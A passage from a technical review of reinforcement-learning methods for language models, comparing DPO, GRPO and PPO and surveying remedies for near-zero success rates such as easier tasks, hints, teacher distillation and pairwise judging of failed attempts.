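| WebWalkerQA | 60.0% | 61.7% | 58.0% |

Each agent wins on three benchmarks. This supports the claim that a strong agent does not need online training, but it does not show that DPO is as good as GRPO, because the agents learned from different tasks and demonstrations. OffSeeker already had most of its ability before DPO.

A fairer comparison is how much each method adds to its own supervised starting point. DPO added between 1.0 and 3.9 points to OffSeeker. In the same paper's table, online training added 8.1 points on GAIA and 15.8 on the Chinese BrowseComp to WebSailor-v2, an agent with 30 billion parameters. For DeepDive, which has 9 billion, it added 3.0 points on XBench-DeepSearch but lowered the Chinese BrowseComp score by 0.6. Online training produced the larger gains, but not consistently, and the models differ too much in size and data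 for a firm conclusion. Truong and colleagues, who tested both methods on the same tasks, found that GRPO performed much better than ordinary DPO.

Offline training still has search costs, because the data must first be generated. Zhou and colleagues' figure of zero covers only the training itself. Their synthetic tasks took 11.2 tool calls on average, so 33,000 successful attempts needed roughly 370,000 calls, about as many as the 350,000 searches in the GRPO trial. That total excludes the attempts they discarded and those behind the DPO pairs. The saving is that other people can now reuse the data.

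In a small student project, a 3-billion-parameter Llama model played text-based cooking games and at first won none of them. Supervised training on the winning moves supplied with the games raised its success rate on 500 new games to 37%. DPO on the same moves, each paired with a random wrong one, reached only 6%, largely because it made wrong moves less likely without making the right ones much more likely. PPO, which had to find its rewards by playing, stayed at 0%. Adding DPO after supervised training barely changed the success rate, at 36%, but shortened the average game from 10.0 moves to 8.9. The project is weak evidence about how the DPO and PPO losses compare, because the offline methods were given the winning moves, while PPO was not and had little training time. It is better evidence that demonstrations matter more than either loss when a model never succeeds on its own.

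### How rare the successes were

Most of these experiments began with models that already succeeded often:

| Experiment | Success rate before the methods diverged |
|---|---|
| Text-based cooking games | 0% |
| CodeContests, PPO and DPO | 0.9% of problems within ten attempts |
| Web research, OffSeeker | 11% to 60% |
| GSM8K, eight algorithms | 11% to 76% |
| Mathematics, offline and online DPO | 24% to 47% |
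| GSM8K, offline and online GRPO | 94% |

These rates are for test problems, and p may have been higher on the training problems, especially those whose solutions the model had already imitated.

The finding that online DPO and GRPO perform about equally comes entirely from the lower half of this table. Even there, Lanchantin and colleagues had to skip roughly half the mathematics problems in each batch because there was no contrast between the answers. At p = 0.001 they would have skipped nearly all of them. The two methods might still perform equally, but only because neither would have much to learn from. Zhao and colleagues note more generally that online preference optimisation can correct how a model ranks its own responses but remains limited to what the model produces.

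A different method did better in each of the two experiments at the top of the table. PPO succeeded on CodeContests, where a few problems were within the model's reach, and failed in the cooking games, where none were. This suggests that the average success rate matters less than whether some tasks in the training set have a usable p. PPO's gains on CodeContests probably began with those few problems, although Xu and colleagues do not report which problems the gains came from.

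### Published recipes

Developers who publish their training recipes often use both methods. *Visual Generation in the New Era* (2026) surveys ten technical reports on image generators and finds that developers have converged on combining DPO and GRPO in the reinforcement-learning stage. Reports on language models differ more, mainly in which method comes first.

Several training pipelines put DPO before reinforcement learning. *Thomson* (2026), published in August, describes two stages of DPO, one for general preferences and one for long agent tasks, as a much cheaper way to prepare the model for reinforcement learning. *Limite 1B* (2026), from November, describes training that starts with a long distillation stage, in which the small model learns from a larger one. A short DPO run follows, and then reinforcement learning alternates with brief supervised stages. Liquid AI's LFM2 models also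 went through DPO before reinforcement learning.

*Apertus 1.5* (October 2026) reverses the order. It reports that both of its language models went through reinforcement learning first, and that preference training then improved qualities such as helpfulness, honesty and instruction following. The 8-billion-parameter model received only online DPO. The 70-billion-parameter model also went through offline DPO between reinforcement learning and online DPO, with the same prompts but stored responses.

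Online DPO can also be used without a later stage of reinforcement learning. *Ministral 3* (2026) describes instruction-following models trained with supervised learning and then online DPO, with a reward model judging the responses. It reports that this matched human preferences significantly better than offline DPO and helped stop the models from generating text endlessly. A stored dataset would rarely contain that fault, so offline DPO has little chance to correct it. *Phoenix-VL 1.5 Medium Technical Report* (2026) adds online DPO as a further alignment step and weights each pair by the reward model's confidence, so a 55% preference is treated as weak.

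These choices show what developers found practical, but hardly any of the reports compare different orders. A developer may put DPO first because it takes less compute, because the previous model was trained that way, or because the preference data were ready earlier.

*Olmo 3* (2025), the report on a family of open models, compares the effect of 1,000 steps of reinforcement learning with verifiers on two versions of a 7-billion-parameter model, one with supervised training only and one that had also been through DPO. The DPO version did better overall, and the other version did not overtake it on any evaluation. However, the developers filtered the training problems separately for each version, and the DPO version had received more training in total. The test supports adding DPO before reinforcement learning, but it does not show whether spending the same effort on more reinforcement learning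 would have worked as well.

Lanchantin and colleagues used online DPO for both mathematics and open instructions, which provides some evidence on the effect of order when the method is fixed. Training on instructions first and mathematics second gave 54.7% on Math500 and 71.9% on AlpacaEval. The reverse order gave 33.3% and 78.8%, so the later training on instructions erased the gains in mathematics and left the score below its starting level. Mixing the two from the start gave 57.3% and 65.6%. These results are a reason for caution about putting preference training last, as *Apertus 1.5* does. However, Phoenix-VL's developers report that their model kept its reasoning ability after online DPO, a stage they stopped early, once its scores had levelled off.

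## Reaching a first success when every attempt fails

PPO never won a cooking game because it never sampled a win to learn from. Prakash and Buvanesh (2025) studied this problem in *What Can You Do When You Have Zero Rewards During RL?*, using a puzzle whose difficulty they could set exactly.

### Four methods that stayed at zero

The puzzle is a star-shaped graph with several branches running outward from a centre. The prompt lists the connections, and the model has to write the path from the centre to a given end point. The hard version has ten branches of ten nodes each, and a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model never solved it. A model that could reliably follow a branch would be right one time in ten by picking a branch at random. The model must therefore be failing either to follow a branch to its end or to give the answer in the required form.

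Prakash and Buvanesh tried four methods on it:

- **Dr. GRPO**, with groups of five responses.
- **VinePPO**, which cuts a response into steps and lets the policy finish it three times from before and after each step. The advantage of a step is the change in the share of continuations that succeed.
- **Rewarding Progress**, which scores steps in the same way, but with continuations from a different policy, called the prover. It adds these scores to the ordinary advantage.
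- **Best-of-N-aware fine-tuning**, which rewards the policy for at least one success among N attempts, to encourage variety.

All four methods learned a small version with three branches of three nodes, which the starting model solved about 20% of the time. VinePPO learned it in fewer updates than Dr. GRPO. On the hard version, all four stayed at zero success, even though the two step-level methods trained about five times as long as the others.

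Step-level credit vanishes when no continuation succeeds, because the estimated value is 0 both before and after the step, so the difference is 0. These methods divide the credit for a success among the steps that led to it, so they need at least one success. *RewardFlow* (2026) reports the same limit for a method that merges a group's attempts into one map and credits actions that lead towards a successful end. If no attempt reaches such an end, every action gets zero credit and only the KL penalty still affects the weights.

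Using a capable prover did not help either. Prakash and Buvanesh tried two provers that solved the hard puzzle about 65% and 85% of the time, and these gave non-zero step advantages in 50% to 60% of cases. The policy still solved nothing, and its responses often broke down into repeated characters. Prakash and Buvanesh suspect that the provers were too unlike the policy. A partial answer that a strong prover can complete may be of no use to a policy that can't complete it.

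Best-of-N-aware fine-tuning, by contrast, does learn from failures, but its weights on failed responses become very large when nearly every response fails. On an intermediate version of the puzzle, these weights pushed the policy away from its own responses and into repetitive output. A strong KL penalty early in training prevented this breakdown but did not lead to any successes.

Mathematics problems gave a similar result. *POPE* (Qu, Setlur and colleagues, 2026) collected problems that a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model had failed 128 times each. Adding an entropy bonus or raising the upper clipping limit made the policy's outputs increasingly random, but the policy solved no more problems. Rewarding at least one success in k attempts made results worse as k grew. That objective is 1 − (1 − p)^k, where p is the probability that a single attempt succeeds, so it is zero when p is zero.

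### Adding easier tasks

Prakash and Buvanesh then left Dr. GRPO unchanged and altered only the training set, mixing the hard graphs with easier ones in equal proportions:

| Graphs added to the hard ones | Result on the hard graphs |
|---|---|
| None | no success |
| Five branches of five nodes | learned |
| Two branches of five nodes | no useful progress |
| Five branches of two nodes | no useful progress |
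| All three kinds | learned |

On graphs with two branches, the model learned to explore two branches and then commit to an answer, which fails when there are ten. On graphs with two-node branches, it learned to look the answer up in the list of connections and never had to backtrack. In both cases the training reward levelled off near 0.5, because the model solved only the easy half of the mixture. Only the five-by-five graphs required following a branch, backing out and trying the next. Prakash and Buvanesh recommend including every difficulty available, because it is hard to know in advance which easy tasks require this kind of search.

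Training on the easier five-by-five graphs alone was enough for the weaker prover to solve 65% of the hard graphs. Training on an equal mixture of easy and hard graphs raised this to 85%. The hard graphs probably gave no signal at first, then became useful once training on the easier ones had raised the success probability p.

Qu and colleagues found the reverse on mathematics. They mixed 256 hard problems with 256 that the model solved about 30% of the time. The model improved faster on the hard problems at first, but levelled off at a lower success rate than when it trained on the hard problems alone. Adding problems with a success rate of about 60% gave an even worse result. When they paired one hard problem with one easy one, learning sped up slightly if the two were closely related and slowed down a lot if they were unrelated.

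In ray interference, training keeps improving tasks that already earn rewards, at the expense of those that do not. For the one-parameter policy used earlier, the gradient at p = 0.3 is about 210 times as large as at p = 0.001. If two tasks with these values of p share the same weights, the easier one largely determines how the weights change.

The two results are compatible. The same procedure solves every graph problem, whereas two competition problems may have little in common. The hard mathematics problems also provided a weak signal that the easy problems competed with, while the hard graphs provided none. A run of 128 failures shows only that p is below about 2.3%, and ordinary training eventually found rewards on about 6% of the hard mathematics problems.

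Changing a problem's format can also make it easier. *Cog-DRIFT* (2026) takes problems that a model failed 64 times and rewrites them in easier formats. Training on correct answers to the rewritten problems also improved the model on the original ones. If the new format is a four-option question, blind guessing succeeds a quarter of the time. All eight attempts in a group would then fail only 10% of the time, but many of the rewarded answers would be guesses.

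The survey *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026) describes DELTA-Code, a method for programming tasks that first rewards the share of tests passed and later rewards only passing all of them. It also describes a reverse curriculum, in which the model first completes a known solution from a point near the end, then from earlier and earlier points.

### Hints that disappear after training

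A known solution can also be used to write a hint for the prompt. The tasks and the verifier stay the same, but the policy succeeds more often with the hint. If a hint raises the success rate p from 0.001 to 0.05, the share of groups of eight with a signal rises from 0.8% to 34%. A hint that gives the answer away is useless, because every attempt then passes and the group again gives no signal.

Liao, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Hinting Language Models Enhance Reinforcement Learning*, let the policy write its own hints. Their method, SAGE, first samples a group without a hint. If all attempts fail, the policy reads a reference solution and writes a short plan from it, and SAGE samples a new group with that plan in the prompt. It moves through up to three levels of detail until an attempt succeeds. They compared it with several alternatives on the same 15,000 mathematics problems,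 and the table gives average accuracy on six benchmarks, always without hints:

| Training | Llama 3.2, 3 billion | Qwen2.5, 7 billion | Qwen3, 4 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 17.8% | 37.8% | 65.8% |
| GRPO | 21.9% | 41.1% | 68.7% |
| GRPO with self-written hints (SAGE) | 23.9% | 42.3% | 70.0% |
| GRPO with hints from GPT-5.2 | 21.5% | 41.0% | 68.5% |
| GRPO with one teacher solution per group | 14.7% | 41.7% | 60.6% |
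| Imitation of teacher solutions only | 8.2% | 23.2% | 41.5% |

SAGE's gain over GRPO is largest for Llama, which had the most unsolved problems. Under GRPO, Llama never produced a correct response to 40.2% of the training problems. Even with SAGE's hints, 30.0% remained unsolved. SAGE also took 2.3 times as long as GRPO for the same number of steps on the Qwen2.5 model, and GRPO might have caught up if trained for that long. A faster version of SAGE sets the hints' level of detail based on the previous pass over the data. It took 1.2 times as long as GRPO and averaged 23.0%, 41.9% and 68.9%.

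The clearest test used 4,500 problems that Qwen3 had never solved during an earlier training run. Accuracy on the benchmarks rose steadily during training with self-written hints. Without hints, accuracy fell as training went on, which Liao and colleagues attribute to overfitting on the few problems that became solvable.

What the model learns with a hint must still carry over to the prompt without one. Qu and colleagues explain this transfer with an intermediate state, such as a half-written program that contains the right idea. Suppose the model reaches that state in 1% of attempts and finishes correctly from there 10% of the time, so its success probability p is 0.001. Training with a hint that leads straight to the state could raise the chance of finishing correctly from there to 90%. Without the hint, p would then be 0.009, and 7% of groups of eight attempts would contain a success,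 even though the model would be no better at finding the idea itself.

The POPE method uses the opening of a human solution as a hint. For each problem, it finds the shortest opening from which the starting model succeeds at least once, if there is one, then trains on equal numbers of hinted and unhinted prompts. It solved about 10% more of the hard training problems than standard training did, and it avoided the plateau when easy problems were in the mixture.

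Qu and colleagues tested their explanation by telling the model not to restate or revisit anything in the hint. The model then solved more problems with hints but fewer without them. When the model is allowed to revisit the hint, it also practises from states it could reach without it, and this overlap seems to help it solve problems without hints.

Methods differ in which prompt the update is for. SAGE raises the probability of a successful response given the hinted prompt. When Liao and colleagues sampled with the hint but applied the update to the original prompt, average accuracy on the hardest problems' model fell from 59.2% to 56.5%. *Off-Context GRPO* (2026) also applies the update to the original prompt, but it corrects for the difference by importance sampling, which weights each response by

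w = π(y | x) / π(y | x, hint)

With an exact correction, the expected gradient is as small as it was without hints, though its estimate is less noisy because successes are no longer rare. For example, if hints raise the success rate from 0.001 to 0.5, the average weight of a successful response is 0.001/0.5 = 0.002.

The opening of a solution can come from another policy instead of a person. *Reuse your FLOPs* (2026) starts responses from parts of another policy's correct reasoning traces, and finds that a fairly small collection of these traces is enough for the model to learn from problems it rarely solves.

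When no solution is available, an explanation of the failures may be enough. Tiwari, Sareen and colleagues (2026) returned to the star-graph puzzle in *Learning, Fast and Slow*, with feedback on where each path went wrong. A second language model used this feedback to rewrite the instructions in the prompt while reinforcement learning continued to train the policy. Rewards began to appear around step 50, compared with about step 250 for reinforcement learning alone.

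These instructions are harder to remove afterwards than a hint. On HoVer-hard, a fact-checking task, the trained model scored 21.2% with its rewritten prompt and 11.6% with the original.

### Correct solutions from a teacher

A more direct remedy is to change the responses instead of the prompts, by training on correct solutions that the policy did not write. If one such solution were added to seven failed attempts, GRPO would give it an advantage of +2.65, and DPO could use it as the chosen response in a pair. But Xu and colleagues used stored solutions this way in their iterative DPO runs, which made the model worse.

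The last two rows of the table above are also discouraging. Inserting one solution from DeepSeek-R1, a much stronger model, into each group beat GRPO for only one of the three models. Imitating the solutions without reinforcement learning left all three far below their starting points. Some of that loss may come from the limit of about 8,000 tokens per response, since a model that copies DeepSeek-R1's long reasoning can reach the limit before it finishes.

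Qu and colleagues found that a model trained on human solutions for long enough memorised them and then explored too little. If training stopped early, the model could not write reliably in either its own style or that of the solutions. *Learn Hard Problems During RL with Reference Guided Fine-tuning* (2026) tries to bring the two styles closer by interleaving the model's own reasoning with parts of an expert solution, then training the model to imitate the result before reinforcement learning begins.

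A teacher model can also comment on the student's failed attempts. In on-policy distillation, the student writes a response and the teacher supplies its own probability for every token. Each token then has the advantage

A_t = log π_teacher(token) − log π_student(token)

so even a silent group produces an update. The signal has two weaknesses. The teacher usually finds the student's tokens less likely than the student does, so most advantages are negative. The teacher's judgement of later tokens is also unreliable once the response has gone wrong.

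Han, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *Distill Where You Fail*, therefore use the teacher only when all eight of the student's attempts fail. They weight its advice by its own success rate on the problem, so a teacher that also fails eight times contributes nothing. They apply the advice only to tokens where the student is uncertain or the two models disagree strongly, and they add imitation of a correct teacher solution. With a 1.7-billion-parameter student and a 4-billion-parameter teacher, average accuracy on four mathematics benchmarks was:

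| Training | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| GRPO | 51.6% |
| GRPO plus distillation on every problem | 50.7% |
| Distillation on failed problems only | 51.4% |
| … with weights for the teacher's success rate | 52.7% |
| … and a selection of tokens | 53.2% |
| … and imitation of correct solutions | 55.4% |

Imitation brought the largest single gain, but it depended on the earlier refinements. With plain distillation and imitation, the model reached only 51.7%. On programming, by contrast, simply combining GRPO with distillation raised the average from 60.0% to 64.5%, and the full method reached 67.1%. The extra computation was moderate because all-failed problems made up only about 16% of the batch at the start of one run. For the same reason, the experiments do not show how the method performs when every attempt fails on nearly all problems.

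### Giving the sparse reward to a stronger model

Sang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond GRPO and On-Policy Distillation*, move the reinforcement learning itself to the teacher. If the student's p is 0.001 and a larger model's is 0.05, a group of eight from the larger model is about 42 times as likely to contain a signal. Their procedure has three main stages:

1. Train the larger model with GRPO on the available problems.
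2. Train the student to match its next-token probabilities on the larger model's solutions.
3. Let the student write its own solutions and match the larger model's probabilities there too.

The second stage brings the student close enough for the third to work. Without it, the student writes text that the teacher finds very unlikely, and a few extreme tokens dominate the update. The table compares this procedure with training the student directly on the same problems:

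| Student and test | Direct GRPO | Distilled from untrained teacher | Distilled from GRPO-trained teacher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3, 1.7 billion, MATH | 75.9% | 71.5% | 79.3% |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion, MATH | 59.8% | 55.4% | 62.1% |
| Qwen2.5, 7 billion, HumanEval | 87.9% | 87.5% | 91.2% |

Without training on the reward, even the 70-billion-parameter Llama teacher produced a worse student than direct GRPO did. The order of the stages also mattered. When Sang and colleagues held back half of the problems, the distilled Qwen3 student scored 75.4%, and GRPO on the held-back half raised this to 78.5%. The same number of extra updates on old problems gave only 75.7%.

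The comparison holds the number of labelled problems fixed, but training a larger model takes more compute. The results support moving a sparse reward to a model that can learn from it. None of the students started with a success rate near zero, and the gain could be greater for a student that never succeeds. If the larger model also never succeeds, its GRPO run will stall for the same reason.

### What step-level rewards cost

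VinePPO's faster progress on the small graphs suggests that step-level credit should at least help once some attempts succeed. Singh, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Are Dense Rewards Worth Their Tokens in GRPO?*, holding total compute equal. They cut each response at five points and sampled four continuations from each. With evenly spaced cuts, a continuation averages about half the length of a full response, so the twenty continuations use about as many tokens as ten full responses. Counting the original response, that is about ten elevenths of all tokens, and the measured share was 91%.

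For a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model on MATH, the outcome depended on what they held equal:

| Held equal | Step-level reward compared with GRPO |
|---|---|
| Number of updates | 1.5 points ahead |
| Training time | 7.8 points behind |
| Generated tokens | 14.3 points behind |

With the same number of tokens, GRPO made 584 updates and the step-level method made 50. Using one continuation per cut narrowed the gap to 6.8 points at equal tokens and 2.2 points at equal training time. A small learned critic, which needs no continuations, came within a point of GRPO at equal tokens but fell slightly behind at equal training time.

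The evidence is strong for tasks that a model sometimes solves. GRPO reached about 41% accuracy in these runs, so it had many mixed groups to learn from and needed little help. The graph study had already shown that continuations add nothing at p = 0.

The question is still open for success rates in between. A continuation of the policy's own unfinished response is, on average, exactly as likely to succeed as a fresh attempt, and it uses about half as many tokens. With the tokens needed for eleven fresh attempts, the step-level method can generate one full response and twenty continuations, so it would produce nearly twice as many successes. These would be less varied, because many share a beginning, and the method uses the continuations only to score steps. Neither study tests whether this trade-off is worthwhile at p = 0.001.

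### Choosing a remedy

The pilot described earlier gives an estimate of p and should rule out a broken verifier or a poor prompt template. The trainer should then compare p with N, the total number of attempts the run will make at each task. With eight attempts per pass and twenty passes, N is 160, and a task with p = 0.001 has only a 15% chance of producing at least one success, so its p is effectively zero for that run.

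| Success rate | Help available | What to try first |
|---|---|---|
| Moderate: most groups are mixed | none needed | GRPO or online DPO, with a preference for tasks solved about half the time |
| Tiny: N · p is above 1, but most groups are silent | a reference solution | hints, only for groups in which every attempt fails |
| Tiny | related easier tasks | a mixture, while checking that the hard tasks keep improving |
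| Tiny | none | more attempts at the tasks closest to being solved |
| Zero: N · p is well below 1 | easier versions of the same task | a mixture of all difficulties |
| Zero | a reference solution | the shortest hint that produces a success |
| Zero | a teacher that solves the task | distillation and correct solutions, on failed tasks only |
| Zero | a larger model that sometimes solves it | GRPO on the larger model, then distillation |
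| Zero | none | leave the task out for now |

Singh and colleagues found support for preferring tasks solved about half the time. This preference raised accuracy by 0.8 and 1.7 points on two of six models for the same number of tokens, though doubling GRPO's initial learning rate raised it nearly as much. Targeting a 25% success rate instead removed the gain.

A task left out at the start should be tested again in the pilot at intervals, since training on other tasks can raise its probability of success, p. Training only on five-by-five graphs raised the success rate on the hard graphs from zero to 65%.

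## Learning from comparisons among failed attempts

A pass/fail verifier cannot rank attempts that all fail, but a person or language model reading them may notice that one has the right algorithm with a faulty loop, while another is based on a misreading of the task. This is the only case in which preferences add information to a pass/fail score.

### How much a judgement is worth

A label that comes out positive with probability p carries, on average,

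H(p) = −p · log₂ p − (1 − p) · log₂(1 − p)

bits of information. At p = 0.001 that is 0.011 bits. Now take two failed attempts, either of which is equally likely to be the closer to working, and a judge that picks the closer one 75% of the time. Its verdict carries 1 − H(0.75) = 0.19 bits. The pass/fail labels of both attempts together carry 0.023 bits, so the comparison is worth about eight times as much. Even a judge that is right only 56% of the time matches a single label.

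Unlike a verifier's pass/fail label, which measures success, a judge's comparison reflects the judge's criterion for progress. Suppose the judge actually compares polish, such as tidy structure and confident comments. It picks the more polished program 75% of the time, and the more polished program is closer to working 60% of the time. If the two kinds of error are independent, the judge picks the closer program with probability 0.75 × 0.6 + 0.25 × 0.4 = 0.55. Its verdict then carries 0.007 bits about which program is closer, less than one pass/fail label carries about success.

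Verdicts within a group are also partly redundant, because a judge that prefers A to B and B to C will usually prefer A to C. Eight attempts make 28 pairs, but a complete ranking of them carries at most log₂(8!), or 15.3 bits, even if the judge never errs.

### Overtaking in Enduro

An early example is *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017), which used RLHF to train agents to play seven Atari games without access to the score. People watched pairs of clips one to two seconds long and chose the better one, about 5,500 times per game.

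In the driving game Enduro, the agent has to overtake other cars, which random steering rarely achieves. A3C, a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm of the time, therefore had difficulty learning from the game's score. People tended to prefer clips that showed any progress towards passing a car, and the agent trained on their choices did better than A3C.

As a control, the experiment included a simulated judge that compared clips by the game's score and called a tie if neither clip earned any points. The agent trained on these comparisons had the same difficulty as A3C. Comparisons alone therefore did not help. People did better because they could recognise when the agent was getting close to overtaking. However, the human result comes from a single run, and on most of the games human choices worked no better than the simulated judge's. On Qbert, the agent trained by people never got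 past the first level, possibly because the short clips were hard to evaluate.

### Training on two wrong answers

Yao, Ding and colleagues (2024) ran the most direct test with language models in *Varying Shades of Wrong*. They sampled answers to four kinds of question, discarded the correct ones, and asked language models which of two wrong answers was less wrong. They checked these verdicts against a measure of closeness to the correct answer for each kind of question. For example, if the shortest path through a network has length 5, an answer of 8 is closer than one of 11.

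GPT-4o picked the closer answer in 56.2% of direct comparisons, and in 62.4% when only pairs on which it gave the same verdict in both orders were kept. GPT-4o also scored each answer from 0 to 5. These scores correctly ranked 64.1% of pairs in the half with the largest score gaps, and 70.9% in the tenth with the largest gaps.

They then trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model with DPO on 4,000 pairs of its own answers. The table shows its accuracy on two of the tasks, a puzzle with three blanks to fill in and the shortest-path problem:

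| Pairs used for DPO | Fill-in puzzles | Shortest paths |
|---|---|---|
| None | 55.5% | 14.2% |
| Two wrong answers, ranked by GPT-4o's scores (top tenth of gaps) | 58.4% | 29.2% |
| Two wrong answers, ranked by measured closeness | 57.6% | 18.2% |
| One right and one wrong answer | 80.5% | 15.3% |

Pairs with a right answer worked far better than pairs of wrong answers on the puzzles, which the model already solved about half the time. On shortest paths, where right answers were scarcer, pairs of wrong answers doubled accuracy and the other pairs hardly helped. This result is encouraging for sparse feedback, but the advantage of wrong-answer pairs shrank when the answers came from three models instead of one (30.3% against 26.8%). Training only on wrong answers raised accuracy by an average of 4.5 points across all four tasks and every way of ranking.

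Surprisingly, GPT-4o's imperfect scores helped more than the measure of closeness itself. Across all settings, Yao and colleagues found no significant correlation between a judge's accuracy and the gain in correct answers. Only GPT-4o's pairs were filtered for large gaps, so the size of the gaps may matter more than the accuracy of the ranking. Chance may also play a part, because each task had about 60 test questions or fewer. GPT-4o was also much stronger than the model being trained, and its accuracy fell by about a fifth when it judged its own wrong answers. A developer training the strongest available model may therefore not find a judge this good.

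### Pairs of weak responses

In *The Delta Learning Hypothesis*, Geng, Ivison and colleagues (2025) labelled preference pairs without a judge, always treating the larger model's response as the better one. They took the 8-billion-parameter Tülu 3 model after supervised training and used DPO to make it prefer the responses of a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model to those of a 1.5-billion-parameter one. GPT-4o agreed with 80.5% of the labels. The model's average over eleven benchmarks rose from 57.2% to 63.4%. Training on Tülu 3's original preference data gave 63.0%, although those responses came from much stronger models and GPT-4o had rated them.

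The average makes the training responses look weaker than they were. The 3-billion-parameter Qwen model solves 63.1% of MATH problems, twice as many as the student did at the start. GSM8K gives a cleaner test. The responses came from Qwen models with 1.5 and 0.5 billion parameters, which score 66.2% and 39.2%. The student already scored 76.0%, and training on their responses raised it to 79.8%. In another experiment, imitating weaker models' responses lowered an 8-billion-parameter Llama model's average from 63.9% to 56.1%, while DPO on pairs containing the same responses raised it to 64.5%.

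Geng and colleagues use a simple classifier to explain how a student model can improve by learning from two weaker teachers. They represent each model as a direction in space and measure its quality by the cosine of its angle with the ideal direction. Suppose the student has a quality of 0.8 and the teachers have 0.3 and 0.1. Training on pairs moves the student along the difference between the teachers' directions, and the part of that difference that points towards the ideal is 0.3 − 0.1 = 0.2. The rest is error, but in a space with many dimensions it is almost unrelated to the student's own error. A short move therefore helps, while a long one lets the teachers' errors build up. If all three models' errors are unrelated, the student's accuracy rises from 79.5% to a peak of 79.6%, so the improvement that their theorem guarantees may be tiny.

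The gain depended on the gap in quality between the paired responses. Across 21 pairings of Qwen models, the gain grew until the average gap reached about 0.55 points on a five-point scale, then levelled off. Pairing a 72-billion-parameter model with a 32- or 14-billion-parameter model hurt performance. Both responses in those pairs were much better than the student's own, and DPO made both less probable.

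Many of these responses were correct, so the study is about differences in quality rather than between failures. Two failures by the same policy at the same task may also be much more alike than the outputs of two different models, which would leave a smaller difference to learn from.

### Pairwise judges in online training

A pairwise judge can also supply the reward in GRPO. *Pref-GRPO* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025) did this with an image generator. The generator produces eight images for each prompt, a judge compares every pair, and each image's reward is the share of its comparisons that it wins. On a benchmark of how faithfully images follow their prompts, the starting model scored 61.3%, training on a conventional reward model's scores gave 63.6%, and training on win rates gave 69.5%. Training on the conventional model's scores also pushed the images towards an unnaturally dark style,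 which training on win rates did not. However, the pairwise judge was a different model from the conventional reward model, so the better results may have come from a better judge rather than from the use of comparisons.

Wang and colleagues blame the dark images on GRPO's standardisation, which magnifies meaningless gaps between very close scores. Win rates are more spread out, but GRPO standardises them too. If a judge ranks eight nearly identical failures without ties, the win rates run from 0 to 1 in steps of 1/7, and the top response gets an advantage of +1.53 even if it is barely better than the rest. Win rates therefore help only if the judge orders similar responses more reliably than a scorer does.

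In *General Preference Reinforcement Learning*, Umer, Mohsin and colleagues (2026) trained a Bradley-Terry reward model and a pairwise preference model on the same data, then used each to train the same 8-billion-parameter Llama model online. The preference model compares responses on three learned dimensions, and their method standardises the scores on each dimension separately before adding them. With 8-billion-parameter judges, their method won 56.5% of length-corrected comparisons on AlpacaEval, compared with 41.9% for GRPO with the Bradley-Terry model.

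Keeping the dimensions separate seems to matter more than the pairwise form, as does a controller that reduces the weight of any dimension that starts to dominate. The pairwise form probably didn't make the difference, because in two other training methods that reduce the comparisons to one number, the same kind of preference model scored 1.4 to 4.5 points below the Bradley-Terry model. All of these tests used open-ended instructions, where no response is simply a failure.

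Pairwise judging also requires many comparisons. A group of G responses has G(G − 1)/2 pairs, which is 28 for a group of eight and 2,016 for a group of 64. *Open Rubric System* (2026) describes a scheme that picks one response at random and compares the others only with that one, which takes seven comparisons for a group of eight. But a quarter of the time, the chosen response will be the best or the worst of the eight, and the comparisons will not distinguish among the other seven. *Think Before You Score* (2026) argues for scoring each response on its own during training and using comparisons only to train the scorer.

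### Partial credit from scores and text

Scores with more than two levels can also rank failures. The share of tests passed is one example, but many tasks have no tests. *Expert-Guided Rubrics as Dense Reward Signals for Reinforcement Learning in Non-Verifiable Domains* (Bansal, Amer and colleagues, 2026) trained a 1.7-billion-parameter model to rewrite search queries. Experts graded about 100 rewrites and explained their grades. The researchers turned these explanations into a rubric with four weighted criteria, had a language model score rewrites against it, and combined that score with a measure of how well the search had worked.

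With this reward, 44% of groups contained some difference in reward, against 6.5% with a pass/fail reward. Retrieval improved by up to 6%. But most of the new signal probably did not come from failures. Under the pass/fail reward, every attempt failed in only 18.3% of groups, which implies that every attempt succeeded in about three quarters of all groups. Even with the graded reward, 56% of groups provided no signal.

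Written feedback can identify what went wrong as well as which attempt was better. *Self-Retrospection Distillation* (2026) gives an example with eight failed attempts at a programming problem. Four used up their 8,192 tokens without running any code, and a fifth was cut off after one failed run. The other three ran code until they reached the turn limit, but their algorithm tracked the wrong quantity. The paper's method gives a teacher the lessons from the failures and trains the policy on the teacher's guidance, so a group that gives GRPO no learning signal still produces an update.

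In *RL with Learnable Textual Feedback*, Singh, Sredharan and colleagues (2026) ask what makes textual feedback useful. When they trained a 1-billion-parameter Llama model with GRPO on Python exercises, 74% of groups gave no signal and the reward stayed near zero for about 600 steps. They added a critic, a second language model that comments on the first attempt before the policy tries again. On MATH-500, GRPO alone reached 36.6%. Adding a fixed critic raised this to 39.6%, and training the critic jointly with the policy, with a reward for the policy's later success, raised it to 46.6%.

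Some of the gain over GRPO comes from having a second attempt, but the policy also got one with the fixed critic. The seven-point gap between the two critics suggests that comments the policy can use help much more than comments that are merely plausible. But if no second attempt passes, a critic trained this way has no signal either.

### Comparing or finer grading

In principle, scores contain all the information that comparisons do. If a scorer gives three failures 1, 2 and 4, the scores rank every pair and also show that the third is well ahead. Comparisons can still work better in practice if judges use the scale inconsistently or the scale itself varies. Christiano and colleagues tested this by fitting their reward network to true scores instead of comparisons. Comparisons worked much better on simulated robots, where the size of the rewards varied a lot. On Atari games, where the researchers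 had reduced rewards to little more than their sign, neither method was consistently better.

For wrong answers, GPT-4o's scores were more accurate than its direct comparisons, at least for pairs with a large gap. However, it could score several answers in one prompt, so scoring could also involve comparing them. Together with the Enduro control, this suggests that the new information comes from a judge that can tell failures apart, and that the choice between scores and comparisons mainly affects reliability and cost.

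Neither format works well when the failures are very similar. *Multi-Stakeholder LLM Alignment* (2026) analyses GRPO with a scorer that makes random errors. If the true gap between a response's score and the group average equals the standard deviation of the noise in that gap, the response's advantage has the wrong sign 16% of the time. If the gap is half as large, this rises to 31%.

### How training settles on polished failures

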